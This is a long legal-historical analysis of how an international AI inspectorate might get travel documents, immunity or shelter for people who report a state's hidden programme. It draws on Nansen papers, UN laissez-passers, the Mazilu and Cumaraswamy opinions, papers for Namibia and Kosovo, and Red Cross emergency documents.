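The Nansen agreements for Russians and Armenians covered people who had lost the protection of their old government and had not acquired another nationality. A reporter will usually still be a national of the country they informed on, and that country may refuse to renew their passport. Governments considered almost the same problem in 1927.

A committee of experts had drafted a treaty on a passport for people without a national one. The draft covered people who had a nationality but could not get a passport, or who had reasons for not applying that their country of residence accepted as valid. The Italian delegate objected that the experts had exceeded their instructions, and that the word "passport" implied a tie of nationality. The Netherlands reserved the right to treat as void any passport another government issued to a Dutch subject. Switzerland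 also opposed giving the document to people with a nationality. The conference excluded this group, renamed the passport an "Identity and Travelling Document" and replaced the draft treaty with recommendations. By the end of June 1929, only sixteen governments had adopted them, several with reservations.

Refugees from Nazi Germany made this position hard to maintain. Many were still German nationals, but they had no passport or could not get theirs renewed. The agreements of 1936 and 1938 therefore covered people who lacked German protection "in law or in fact". Under this approach, a reporter whose government refused them all protection could still need a refugee document despite having a nationality. However, the 1938 Convention covered only refugees from Germany and excluded those who had left for reasons of "purely personal convenience".

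### Whose name goes on the document?

In the 1920s, the Russian lawyers had suggested that the League or the ILO run the passport system itself, though they accepted that this went too far for the time being. In 1945 the Intergovernmental Committee's staff took up a similar idea for a new travel document. They offered government experts two versions of the first article. Under the first, states would issue the document, as before; under the second, they would issue it "on behalf of the Intergovernmental Committee", so that national officials would act as the Committee's agents and the document's international authority would come from the Committee.

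The staff saw two advantages in the second version. A document from a single authority would look the same everywhere, so border police would soon learn to recognize it. Issuing travel papers also suited a body whose job was to protect refugees. But even in this version, the most ambitious one, the staff proposed leaving the right of return to national governments. National officials would issue the document as the Committee's agents, then add the return visa as officials of their own state.

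Experts from seven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, met in London in August 1945 and chose the version in which states issued the document. Their report gives no reason. The first page of the staff's draft placed the holder "under the protection of" the Committee. The experts changed this to say only that the holder "comes within the mandate" of the Committee.

Fifteen governments signed the resulting agreement in London on 15 October 1946, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *15 governments will issue recognized travel documents for stateless refugees*. It entered into force on 13 January 1947, as the UK Parliament's *Agreement of the Intergovernmental Conference on the Adoption of a Travel Document* (1946) records. The treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, requires the contracting governments to issue the document to refugees "who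 are the concern of" the Committee, if they are lawfully in the country and have no government's protection. The Committee therefore influenced who qualified, though it issued no documents itself. This may be a more realistic role for an inspectorate than issuing passports. The agreement also provided for another international organization to inherit the Committee's functions. It did not entitle the holder to protection by the issuing state's consuls.

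### What the 1951 Convention lets an international authority do

The 1951 Refugee Convention kept the interwar division of work and made much of it binding law. Article 25 deals with refugees who need help that their own country's authorities would normally give, such as certifying a document. An early French text referred to the High Commissioner for Refugees. According to a UNHCR record, the French delegate, Ordonneau, explained that this text would let each state use its own authorities or an international one, and would not impose duties on the High Commissioner. The United Nations' *Decisions of the Committee on Statelessness and Related Problems* (1950) records that the drafting committee adopted much the same idea on 1 February 1950.

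The United Nations' *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951) requires the state where the refugee lives to arrange for this help to be given by "their own authorities or by an international authority", and the final treaty kept that wording. The chosen authority can deliver, or supervise the delivery of, the documents and certifications that foreigners normally get through their own governments. These papers stand in for the official ones, and people must accept them as true unless there is proof to the contrary. This is an advance on 1928, when a government could admit the League's representative and then decide that his certificates had no official character, but the state still decides whether to involve an international authority.

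Article 25 does not extend to passports. Its last paragraph, as recorded by AALCO, leaves Articles 27 and 28 unaffected, and those articles require the contracting states to issue the papers. Under Article 27, a state must issue identity papers to any refugee in its territory who has no valid travel document. Under Article 28, the right to a travel document depends on staying lawfully in the country, so a refugee without a permit may have a right to an identity paper but not to a travel document. UNHCR's own certificates and the travel documents that the UN later issued to Namibians had a different basis.

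The Schedule to the Convention, which sets the terms of the travel document, finished correcting the 1922 certificate by requiring the issuing state to readmit the holder. In exceptional cases the state can shorten the period for return, but not to less than three months, the same minimum that the experts had proposed in 1945. Drafting records on BNB Legal show that the Schedule also repeats the 1946 clause on consular protection. A reporter with refugee status could therefore travel on the host country's document and return, but would have no right to help from its consuls if a third country arrested them on the way.

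## Who may carry a United Nations laissez-passer, and could a reporter qualify?

The UN laissez-passer is an exception to the pattern of the Nansen papers, because the UN issues it in its own name and no government has to approve the holder. But only officials of the UN and of bodies connected with it may carry one, so a reporter would first have to join the staff.

### What states promised in Article VII

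Article VII of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations lets the UN issue laissez-passers to its officials. Section 24 requires the authorities of member states to accept them "as valid travel documents". This duty binds each state from the day it joins the convention, which is a separate step from joining the UN.

A laissez-passer holder may still need a visa. Under section 25, a state must process the visa application as quickly as possible if the holder has a certificate that the journey is on UN business. The section doesn't oblige the state to grant the visa, although a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the officials' exemption from immigration restrictions. Section 26 gives similar help to experts and other people travelling on UN business who have the certificate but no laissez-passer. Section 27 gives directors and more senior staff the same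 travel facilities as diplomats, and section 28 lets the UN's specialized agencies join the scheme by agreement.

Article VII contains no promise to take the holder back, which the national passport apparently provides. The United Nations (2021) tells officials in its operating procedure for travel documents to carry a valid national passport with the laissez-passer, which complements the passport but does not replace it. Every applicant must also supply a copy of the passport's data page, and the details must match. This is a problem for a reporter, whose government may well refuse to renew the passport.

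### Who counts as an official

A person becomes an official by receiving a letter of appointment under the UN's staff rules, or by belonging to a category of staff that the Secretary-General has listed under section 17 of the convention. To carry a laissez-passer, an official must also need to travel abroad for their duties. The operating procedure excludes consultants, contractors, experts, interns, UN Volunteers and goodwill ambassadors.

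Treaties define who is eligible for a laissez-passer, so UN staff must refuse any request for someone who is not an official. The requirement to hold a national passport looks more flexible, because Article VII does not mention one and the Under-Secretary-General in charge of the programme can make exceptions that do not violate the treaties. The UN might therefore be able to issue a laissez-passer to an official whose government had cancelled their passport, but not to a non-official in the same position.

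Experts and others on UN business can get a United Nations Certificate. The United Nations says this "is not a legal travel document". It confirms the purpose of the journey, and the holder can use it only with a valid passport from their own country. The name must match the passport's machine-readable line, so the certificate can't help someone who needs to travel under a new name. An applicant must also show a service agreement, an appointment letter or similar proof. An inspectorate that adopted the same rules could give a certificate to a visiting witness, but the witness would still need a passport to use it.

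### Where the document stops working

Many governments do more than the convention requires. The UN reports that the number of states that admit laissez-passer holders without a visa on official journeys rose by more than 60 percent between 2012 and 2021. It attributes the increase to better booklets and stricter checks on applicants.

States accept the laissez-passer only for travel that the organization has paid for or authorized. Holders should not use it for private trips or to open a bank account, unless a state's own rules require them to show it. A residence permit normally goes in the national passport, unless the host country wants it elsewhere. Some countries refuse travellers whose papers contain visas or stamps from certain other countries, so the UN issues duplicate laissez-passers to help its staff avoid this problem.

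Officials in some countries treat people who carry a red laissez-passer better than those who carry a blue one. Most staff carry a blue one, while senior directors and those above them carry a red one. The UN sometimes gives a red one to a less senior official whose safe passage would otherwise be in danger. This gives the official no diplomatic privileges, and the UN makes sure the official knows that.

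The laissez-passer remains the UN's property, and officials must return it when they leave, even if it has expired. The UN strongly recommends withholding their final pay until they do. If the booklet is not returned within 30 days, the employing body must normally file an incident report, and the UN passes reports of lost and stolen booklets to Interpol. Anyone who then travels on the booklet risks detention at the border. The UN Development Programme applies the same rule to laissez-passers and certificates. A reporter whose contract ended would therefore lose the document at once, even if they were still in danger.

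### How other organizations get papers for their staff

An AI inspectorate could use the UN's laissez-passer instead of printing its own booklet. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty and the International Criminal Court all obtain laissez-passers from the UN's Geneva office. The legal basis for such a related body is an agreement with the UN and a treaty in which states give the body's staff their privileges, including use of the document. An insert in the booklet can name the employer and the treaty.

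Two UN bodies that collect evidence of atrocities, one for Myanmar and one for Syria, are on the same list. Their work depends on witnesses who may be in great danger, but only their officials can get the laissez-passer. An inspectorate that joined the scheme would face the same restriction.

The European Union has its own laissez-passer, which the presidents of its institutions may issue to members and staff under Article 6 of the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities. Every member state must recognize it. Other countries don't have to, so the protocol lets the European Commission negotiate agreements with them. Interpol, by contrast, asks each member country to recognize the travel document it introduced in 2010 and to waive or speed up visas for official trips. Holders include Interpol employees and national police officers who work with Interpol, but the officers travel on police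 business with their governments' approval.

### Could an organization simply appoint the reporter?

The obvious shortcut is to make the reporter a United Nations official or an expert on mission, but the two positions differ in ways that matter to someone who is fleeing.

| | Official | Expert on mission |
|---|---|---|
| Travel paper | Laissez-passer | Certificate, used with a national passport |
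| Legal process | Immune for official words and acts | Immune for words and acts in the course of the mission |
| Arrest | No general immunity below the most senior ranks | Immune from arrest and detention during the mission |
| Immigration rules | Exempt, with spouse and dependent relatives | No exemption |
| Notice to governments | The UN gives member governments officials' names from time to time | No such rule in the convention |

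An official's post would help more once the reporter had reached the host state, because the reporter and their family could stay there while the job lasted. But the UN would eventually have to give the reporter's name to all its members, including the government the reporter informed on. For a reporter still at home, an expert's immunity from arrest looks more useful, provided it holds against the reporter's own government.

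### Dumitru Mazilu

The International Court of Justice considered that point in 1989. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian jurist nominated by Romania, joined the Sub-Commission, a UN expert body on discrimination and minorities, in 1984. The following year it asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. He was due to present it in Geneva in August 1987 but did not arrive, and Romania's mission told the UN that he was in hospital after a heart attack.

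Mazilu managed to get letters out that gave a different account. He wrote that he had been in hospital but was willing to come to Geneva, and that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit. The government had forced him to retire from his official posts, and officials pressed him to give up the report. His term as a member ended in December 1987, but the Sub-Commission still wanted his report. When it tried to contact him through the Romanian government in 1988, a Romanian diplomat replied that any UN inquiry in Bucharest would be interference in the country's internal affairs.

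In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether section 22 of the convention, which protects experts on mission, applied to Mazilu. Romania objected that its reservation to the convention barred any dispute under it from going to the Court without the consent of every party. The Court answered that the Council was using its separate right under the Charter to ask for legal advice, so the reservation did not prevent the Court from giving an opinion.

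Romania also argued that a rapporteur was not an expert on mission. Even if he was, it said, his immunities applied only in the countries he visited for the work, not in the one where he lived. The second argument was serious because section 22 refers to "journeys" and people usually associate immunity with foreigners.

The Court rejected it unanimously on 15 December 1989. In its view, a mission is a task the UN has entrusted to someone, whether or not it involves travel. The nature of the task is decisive, not the person's pay, contract or length of service. Experts can also rely on their immunities against their own state, unless that state has made a valid reservation to section 22. The convention's text supports this reading, because section 15 denies government delegates any immunity against their own state, while the articles on officials and experts contain no such exception.

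Mazilu was therefore still an expert on mission, even though he could not leave Romania and his term had ended. The Council had asked only whether section 22 applied, so the Court did not decide which privileges Mazilu could claim, or whether Romania had violated them by keeping him at home. Nor did it hold that a state must give an expert a passport or an exit permit, the holding a reporter would need most.

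The opinion did not get Mazilu out of Romania either. He had already sent his text to the UN by roundabout routes, and the UN had circulated it that July. A week after the ruling, a revolution overthrew Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, so nobody found out whether his government would have complied. Mazilu briefly became one of the leaders of the new government. The opinion's lasting effect was to strengthen the UN's legal position, since a government can no longer plausibly argue that an expert's immunity begins at the border.

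### Param Cumaraswamy

Ten years later the Court considered who decides whether an expert was acting in that role. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he spoke to a legal magazine about business cases in Malaysian courts. Companies and lawyers brought four defamation suits against him, demanding more than 100 million dollars in all.

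Secretary-General Kofi Annan found that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. Malaysia's foreign minister then gave the trial court a certificate that left the judge to decide whether he had, and did not mention Annan's finding. The judge let the case go on.

In its opinion of April 1999, the Court held by 14 votes to 1 that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he had said in the interview. The Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption of immunity, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. They must also rule on immunity at the start of the case. This time the Council had used section 30 of the convention, under which the UN and the member state must accept the Court's opinion as decisive. In 2000, a Malaysian judge followed the opinion in one of the suits.

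Together, these rulings give an organization considerable power to protect the people who work for it. If an inspectorate's treaty gave its head the same authority, and the head certified that an engineer had copied a file as part of a mission, the engineer's own courts would have to start from that finding.

### Why a sham appointment would probably fail

UN bodies had openly given Cumaraswamy and Mazilu real tasks before the trouble started. A reporter will usually have disclosed the secret before being appointed. Immunity for acts on the mission would not cover that earlier disclosure, which the home government will want to prosecute. An expert's immunity from arrest might still help while the mission lasted.

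The home government would also ask the Secretary-General for a waiver, because the duty to waive immunity that the UN can do without applies to experts as well as officials. If the engineer's only assignment was to be safe from arrest, it's hard to say what UN work the waiver would harm. The Secretary-General could still refuse for the sake of future informants, but this would come close to admitting that the appointment was for the engineer's benefit.

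If the disagreement then went to the International Court of Justice, Mazilu's case would help the government. The Court considered the nature of his task rather than his title or contract, so it could protect him even though his term had expired. The same approach would reveal that an appointment involved no task. A national judge might also treat the lack of a task as the kind of compelling reason that was missing in Cumaraswamy's case.

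Disguising informants as staff could also harm the inspectors, because a state that caught an inspectorate doing so would have an excuse to delay every inspector at the airport. According to the United Nations, modern booklets are so hard to forge that people who want one illegally now tend to falsify their identity and apply through proper channels. The UN therefore keeps exceptions to a minimum, and it can revoke an officer's authority to certify applications for misuse. Section 21 of the convention also obliges the UN to help governments prevent abuse of officials' privileges.

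An inspectorate may really need an engineer who knows how the hidden programme works, to read documents or plan visits. If it hires the engineer for real duties and pays them as it would anyone else, they lawfully receive a laissez-passer and exemption from immigration rules. This would suit a few reporters with rare skills, but not a driver or a clerk who happened to see something. Even the engineer would need a state's permission to stay once the contract ended.

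### The UN staff detained in Yemen

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, have been detaining UN employees since 2021. They held 73 in June 2026 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen*, 2026) and around 70 in late November (Xinhua, *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen*, 2026). One man, detained since 2024, came home in October (News, *UN welcomes release of staffer detained by Houthis in Yemen*, 2026).

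Two of the detainees have died in custody. The second was Mohammad el Shami of the UN's human rights office, whom the Houthis seized on 6 June 2024. His family could not contact him for two years. They learned of his death about a month after it happened and were not told the cause (family's account in Reuters, *UN rights chief demands Houthis return body of Yemeni staff member*, 2026). The Security Council condemned the death on 1 December and demanded the release of all the detainees (Xinhua, *UN Security Council condemns death of staffer in Houthi detention*, 2026).

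The UN maintains that its Yemeni employees, like its foreign ones, are immune from legal process for their official acts. The Houthis say the employees they have detained belonged to a spy network working for the United States and Israel, which the UN denies. The New Arab's *Houthis detain 10 more Yemeni UN staffers* (2025) notes that spying carries the death penalty in Yemen. By December 2025 the Houthis had sent some of the detainees to a special court, according to The National (2025). A government would probably make the same accusation against a reporter with a UN appointment, and it would sound more believable because the reporter really had passed on secrets.

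The Houthis are not Yemen's internationally recognized government, so a state that cared about its reputation or treaties might behave better. But the Houthis control the prisons, and the UN has had to rely on public demands, talks and Oman as a go-between. It has also moved its humanitarian coordinator out of Sanaa.

Foreign employees have sometimes fared better than local staff. In October 2025 the Houthis detained 12 international staff after a raid on the UN compound in Sanaa, and the UN flew them out within about a week. The Media Line's *UN Flies 12 Staff Out of Yemen After Houthi Detentions* reports that 53 of their colleagues remained in detention. The ten people the Houthis seized that December were all Yemenis. Local staff have no other country to return to and no foreign government to press for their release, and a reporter still in their home country would be in the same position.

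## Has an international organization issued travel documents to people outside its staff?

The United Nations has issued travel documents to people outside its staff at least twice, to Namibians from 1970 and to residents of Kosovo from 2000. In both cases the UN had a claim to govern the place they came from. UNHCR and the International Committee of the Red Cross govern no territory, but they have also given papers to outsiders. Those papers either do much less than the UN's travel documents or depend on governments agreeing to the journey in advance.

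### An administration that could not enter its territory

South Africa had ruled South West Africa, now Namibia, since the First World War, under a mandate from the League of Nations. In October 1966 the UN General Assembly ended the mandate and took over responsibility for the territory. The following May it created a council of eleven member states, later 31, to administer the territory until independence. South Africa stayed and kept the council out. The council, soon renamed the UN Council for Namibia, therefore worked from New York and later also from field offices in Zambia, Botswana and Angola.

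South Africa also refused travel papers to Namibians. According to *Article 81*, a United Nations study of its practice in administering territories, this stopped them from using their right to petition the UN. But in the 1970s the council heard some Namibians in New York and on its visits to Africa.

The General Assembly confirmed in June 1968 that the Council for Namibia could issue travel and identity documents, and the Security Council supported the plan in July 1970, according to the notes to *U.N. Council for Namibia* (1970). The Council for Namibia issued its first documents before the International Court of Justice had addressed the council's position.

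In June 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that UN members had to recognize this. Its formal conclusions concerned South Africa's duty to leave and other states' duty not to help it stay. They did not include a finding that the council was the territory's lawful authority, although the United Nations credits the Court with reaffirming this. A government could comply with the opinion and still turn away a Namibian who carried the council's document. The Assembly only appealed to states to accept the documents, so each government could decide for itself.

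However, the Court did not want the refusal to recognize South Africa's official acts to extend to its registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those records would hurt the inhabitants. An administration in exile could therefore rely on the names and birthdates South Africa had registered to establish people's identity.

### Two students in Lusaka

The council arranged a right of return before it issued any travel documents. In July 1970 it signed agreements with Zambia and Uganda that allowed Namibians with its documents to return to those countries. The agreement with Uganda was an exchange of letters dated 17 July, according to the United Nations (1973). The council used the Zambian text as its working paper in talks with other governments.

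On 30 December 1970 the commissioner's office in Lusaka, Zambia, issued the first two travel documents. Sen (1971), the president of the Council for Namibia, reported this to the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 February 1971*. The holders were Namibians living in Zambia who had won scholarships in Europe. The Zambian government had written a right of return into both documents, valid for two years.

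The UN vouched that the students were Namibian, which South Africa would not do on terms the students could accept. Zambia promised to take them back, and the European governments still decided whether to let them in. Without Zambia's promise, the students would have had a document from the lawful administration of Namibia but nowhere to go when their courses ended, because the UN could not get them into Namibia.

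By the end of the study's review period, over 90 countries had agreed to accept the documents, but only seven had signed agreements to take holders back: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Zaire and Zambia. Governments had also been far more willing to accept Nansen certificates than to promise to readmit their holders. Even sympathetic governments could be slow to sign. Botswana, which borders Namibia, joined the council in 1974 and let it open an office in Gaborone in 1977, but its agreement on the documents dates from 20 August 1981, according to the United Nations' *Text of the agreement between the Republic of Botswana* (1983).

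### Why governments accepted or refused the Namibian papers

In 1971 the council noted with satisfaction that several governments had dropped their earlier doubts about whether the documents were necessary or desirable. Some had indicated that by accepting the documents they also recognized the council. A government that wanted South Africa out of Namibia could easily show this by stamping a student's visa.

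The same connection gave other governments a reason to refuse the documents. Britain declined to recognize them in 1970. It had abstained when the Assembly ended South Africa's mandate, and it doubted that the Assembly had the power to end it. Accepting documents that the council issued as Namibia's administration would have undercut that position. Governments might similarly refuse a reporter's document if accepting it looked like agreeing that the home state had broken a treaty.

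Many governments came to treat the council as Namibia's representative. In November 1977, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization admitted Namibia, represented by the council, as a full member by 112 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The UN's Legal Counsel advised that the council's agreements on travel documents were valid, though an independent Namibia could choose not to continue them.

None of this gave the council any control over who entered Namibia. In 1972 the executive director of the American Committee on Africa, a campaign group, asked for a visa for the territory. The council issued one to see whether South Africa would comply with the UN's decisions and the Court's opinion. He never boarded the plane, and reported that the airline's service manager had stopped him on the South African government's instructions. The head of another organization asked for a visa the following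 year, too late for the council to act, but the council took the request as a sign that it was gaining acceptance.

This visa was for a visitor, so it did not test the Namibians' own documents. But it shows that a government that controls a territory can make a document useless without disputing its validity. South Africa did not have to turn the man back at its border, because the airline had already stopped him.

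### How many Namibians received documents?

The United Nations counts 789 travel documents issued by the end of its review period, almost all by the Lusaka office. That period ended on 31 December 1978, according to the catalogue entry (United Nations, 2002). But the annual reports that the review cites for the travel documents go no later than 1977, so the figure may be about a year out of date. The United Nations Council for Namibia (1978) reported that Lusaka issued about 290 new documents and renewed about 300 between October 1977 and October 1978. If the 789 excludes those new documents, the total by October 1978 was over a thousand.

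The programme was small for its first eight years. The UN's later studies do not give a running total. For 1979 to 1984, they record only that the council kept issuing documents and signing agreements on their acceptance. For 1985 to 1988, they add that the offices in Lusaka and Gaborone issued, renewed and cancelled the documents.

Demand grew a great deal as independence approached. According to the United Nations Council for Namibia (1990), the Lusaka office issued 2,034 new documents, renewed 2,149 and cancelled 405 between June 1988 and the end of August 1989. It also helped holders get visas to take up scholarships and attend conferences. Almost twenty years after the first two documents were issued, the office was still answering questions from foreign governments about whether they were valid.

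The Gaborone office helped Namibians seeking asylum there by obtaining transit visas and letters guaranteeing safe passage through Zambia and Zimbabwe. The council's own document was evidently not enough to get people through those countries.

Most exiles were in Angola. In 1989 the council's Luanda office issued 500 documents to people going home and worked with UNHCR to register and repatriate 35,000, so most returning exiles seem to have travelled without a new document from the council. The council had always meant its papers to last only until Namibia became independent, in March 1990, and could issue its own passports. A reporter, however, might need a substitute for a passport for life.

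### Kosovo, where the UN did control the territory

In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, Security Council resolution 1244 put Kosovo under a UN administration. The United Nations Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) governed from inside the territory, which the Council for Namibia had never been able to do. Many Kosovo Albanians had no papers because Yugoslav and Serbian forces had confiscated or destroyed them during the expulsions that spring.

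Bernard Kouchner, the head of UNMIK, signed its *Regulation No. 2000/18 on Travel Documents* on 29 March 2000. He relied on his authority under resolution 1244, which does not mention travel documents but gives the mission the civil administration of Kosovo. The power to issue them is fairly easy to imply from that mandate, because issuing passports, like running the courts, is an ordinary part of governing a territory.

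The procedure was much like a national passport office's:

1. The applicant had to be in UNMIK's Central Civil Registry as a habitual resident of Kosovo. Nationality did not matter.
2. They applied to the registry in writing and paid a fee.
3. The registrar could refuse only in compelling circumstances, and had to give written reasons.
4. An applicant who met with a refusal could ask the registrar to reconsider, and then appeal to a commission whose decision was final.
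5. The document was valid for up to 24 months, and UNMIK could extend or renew it.

The compelling circumstances included a pending criminal charge that could lead to prison. That makes sense for an administration that also runs the courts and doesn't want suspects to leave. An inspectorate should not copy this rule unchanged, because a home government could then block a reporter's document by bringing charges.

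UNMIK's travel document did not give the holder a nationality or affect the one they already had. Kosovo was still legally part of Yugoslavia, so UNMIK had no nationality to give. This made the document easier for other governments to accept than the Namibian one, because they could put a visa in it without taking a position on whether Kosovo should become independent.

UNMIK also said that the document did not guarantee admission to any other state, which might require a visa. The regulation does not guarantee that the holder can return to Kosovo either. UNMIK hardly needed to guarantee this, since it and the NATO-led force controlled the crossings, and its registry showed that the holder lived there. The UN had needed such a guarantee from Zambia for the Namibian students.

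Even so, each government had to decide for itself whether to recognize the document. Resolution 1244 bound every UN member, but it did not require them to accept the mission's travel documents. The Security Council could probably have added that requirement.

UNMIK stopped issuing the documents in 2008. Kosovo declared independence that February, and its government began issuing passports in July. Documents that UNMIK issued shortly before it stopped would have expired by 2010 unless someone extended them. The new passports gave their holders a nationality but revived the political problem that UNMIK's neutral wording had avoided. Spain, which does not recognize Kosovo as a state, did not accept its ordinary passports until January 2024.

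### The codes that border computers read

Even when a government has agreed to accept a document, airline staff and border officers still need to identify it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the format of travel documents in a standard called Doc 9303. A passport's data page has two machine-readable lines of 44 characters each at the bottom. Characters 3 to 5 of the first line identify the issuer, and characters 11 to 13 of the second line give the holder's nationality.

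Most of the codes are country codes, such as FRA for France. ICAO's standard adds codes for issuers that are not states and for people without a usable nationality.

| Code | Whom or what it identifies |
|---|---|
| UNO | The UN or one of its officials |
| UNA | A UN specialized agency or one of its officials |
| UNK | A resident of Kosovo with a document from UNMIK |
| XPO | Interpol |
| XXA | A stateless person |
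| XXB | A refugee under the 1951 Convention or its 1967 Protocol |
| XXC | Any other refugee |
| XXX | A person of unspecified nationality |

Travel documents record the issuer and the holder's nationality in separate places, so France can issue one to a refugee with FRA on the first line and XXB on the second. These codes show that France is responsible for the document but does not treat the holder as French. Like UNMIK's regulation, the Kosovo code describes the holder as a resident, not a national.

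A code lets a computer sort the document correctly, but the state at the border still decides whether to accept it. Many modern passports also have a chip with the issuer's digital signature. A border computer can check the signature only if it has the issuer's certificate, which governments can exchange through a directory that ICAO runs.

To print its own booklet, a new organization would therefore need a code, secure printing and a certificate that other governments had loaded into their systems. None of this requires territory, so an organization with enough money and cooperation could issue one.

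### A refugee certificate from UNHCR

Where a government does not decide refugee claims itself, UNHCR often does. It gives the people it recognizes as refugees a certificate or card that confirms their status and contains a request that the authorities protect them from forced return. UNHCR can decide claims under its own mandate, without the host government's agreement in each case. But it needs the government's consent to work in the country, and the authorities decide what legal effect the document has there.

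In Malaysia, which has not joined the Refugee Convention, UNHCR's card has no formal legal value. A police officer may decide not to detain someone who shows it, but it does not give the holder a right to live or work in the country.

The certificate is not a travel document. UNHCR has supplied governments with blank booklets for refugee travel documents, but the governments fill them in and issue them. The certificate would help a reporter mainly as evidence, and only if UNHCR decided that the reporter was a refugee.

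### The Red Cross document for one journey

The International Committee of the Red Cross has issued an emergency travel document since 1945, first to people uprooted by the Second World War. By its own count, more than half a million people have used one. The Committee is a private association under Swiss law, not an intergovernmental organization, but states have given it tasks in war through the Geneva Conventions.

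American visa officers refuse the World Service Authority's booklets because a private organization issues them, yet governments let people travel on the Red Cross committee's paper. The committee's reputation must help. Probably more important is that it does not ask a border officer to admit a stranger on its word, because it gets the necessary consents first:

1. The applicant has no valid travel papers and cannot get any.
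2. The country of destination agrees to admit them, normally by promising a visa.
3. The country they are in agrees to let them leave.

Countries on the way may have to give transit visas as well. The committee then issues the document free of charge, for a single one-way journey, and expects it back afterwards. Travellers get an ordinary passport before they look for a visa, but they get this document after the visa is more or less settled, so nobody has to worry about a right of return.

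The requirement for permission to leave is a serious obstacle for a reporter who is still in their own country. A government that has cancelled someone's passport to keep them from leaving is unlikely to let them go with a Red Cross document. The document would be more useful to a reporter who had already reached a neighbouring country and found a more distant country willing to admit them.

The Red Cross travel document is also weak evidence of identity. The committee has no population register and often has to rely on the word of applicants and the people who vouch for them. Fugitive Nazis took advantage of this after the war. Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organizers of the Holocaust, obtained a Red Cross document in Genoa in 1950 under the name Riccardo Klement and sailed to Argentina. Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, had done much the same the year before. An organization that gave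 reporters papers in new names should expect questions about these cases, and could not answer them by citing its good intentions alone.

### What separates the three kinds of paper

| | Namibia | Kosovo | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for issuing | The General Assembly had made the council the territory's administration | The Security Council had put the territory under UN administration | Humanitarian practice that governments accept |
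| Who could hold one | Namibians | Registered habitual residents | People without papers whom a state would admit |
| Where the holder could return | Zambia or another state that had agreed | Kosovo | Nowhere; the journey was one-way |
| Use | Repeated travel, with renewals | Repeated travel for up to 24 months, with renewals | A single journey |

The UN had legal authority over both Namibia and Kosovo, but it controlled the border only in Kosovo. It therefore needed no other country's help with the travel documents it issued there. For Namibia, the UN body that the General Assembly regarded as the country's lawful government had to rely on Zambia's promise to readmit the holders.

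Authority did affect which people the UN could serve. The council could offer documents to Namibians in general, and renew them, because it claimed to act for Namibia. The Red Cross committee, which claims no such authority, has to find a willing government for each journey, and its document expires when the journey ends.

A reporter's home country will normally have a government that other states recognize, even if they suspect it of cheating. No international organization could claim to administer that country or to act for its nationals, so an inspectorate could not rely on what the UN did for Namibians or Kosovo's residents. The inspectorate could follow the Red Cross procedure, provided a government had already agreed to let the reporter in.

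## Can an international organization shelter or hold a person on its own premises?

An international organization can let a reporter stay in its own office while a government decides whether to admit them, and it can refuse to let the police in. But it cannot turn the stay into legal residence or guarantee a safe journey to the airport, and it needs legal authority to lock the person in. The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, faced all of these limits after three of its witnesses asked for asylum in 2011. They spent another three years in its detention centre.

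### What inviolability covers

The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities makes the UN's premises inviolable, so the host state's police may not enter without the UN's consent, even with a warrant from a local court.

But the land still belongs to the host state, whose law generally applies inside, as at the UN's seat in New York. *Undesirable and unreturnable individuals* (Pulvirenti, 2022) describes the International Criminal Court's premises the same way. Someone who sleeps there is still in the Netherlands and needs Dutch permission to stay. The police can wait outside, and the person has to pass them to leave the country.

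The UN does not claim a general right to grant asylum in its buildings, and its agreement with the United States forbids it to shelter people who are avoiding arrest or extradition. It has still sometimes given temporary refuge on humanitarian grounds to people in immediate danger, and then negotiated with the authorities outside. This refuge gives the person no legal status.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in the Asylum case between Colombia and Peru. In January 1949 Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader whom the government accused of military rebellion, took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. Colombia declared that his offence was political and asked Peru to let him leave the country safely, but Peru refused.

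In November 1950 the Court held that Colombia could not bind Peru by deciding alone that the offence was political. Peru also did not have to grant safe passage, because the regional treaty required it only if Peru had asked for the refugee to leave. A state that gives asylum on its own soil is using its own sovereignty, but a person in an embassy is still in the country that wants to arrest them. Protecting them there reduces that country's sovereignty, so it needs a legal basis in each case. In 1951 the Court also held that Colombia did not have to hand over Haya de la Torre. He stayed in the embassy until 1954, when Peru let him go.

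An international organization would have a weaker case than Colombia for sheltering someone on its premises. The Latin American treaties on diplomatic asylum cover places such as embassies and warships, not the offices of international organizations. Colombia also had a country to take the person it was sheltering to once Peru agreed.

### Kabul, Dili and Beijing

Mohammad Najibullah, the president of Afghanistan, tried to fly out of Kabul in April 1992 as his government collapsed. Militiamen turned him back at the airport, and he took refuge in a UN compound. UN negotiators could not persuade the new rulers to let him leave, so he stayed for more than four years. When the Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, their fighters ignored the compound's inviolability and took him away and killed him, and the UN had no means of stopping them.

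In September 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army attacked civilians in East Timor after its people voted for independence. Well over a thousand East Timorese crowded into the UN mission's compound in Dili. The UN planned to withdraw its staff, but some refused to abandon the people inside. On 14 September, aircraft took the remaining staff and the refugees to Darwin. Australia had agreed to take the refugees in temporarily, and Indonesia let them leave.

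A North Korean family of seven entered UNHCR's office in Beijing on 26 June 2001 and asked for protection. China did not accept that they were refugees and could have left them in the office indefinitely, but three days later it let them leave on humanitarian grounds. They travelled through Singapore and the Philippines to South Korea. The International Olympic Committee was about to vote on Beijing's bid for the 2008 Games, which may have made China keener to settle the matter quickly.

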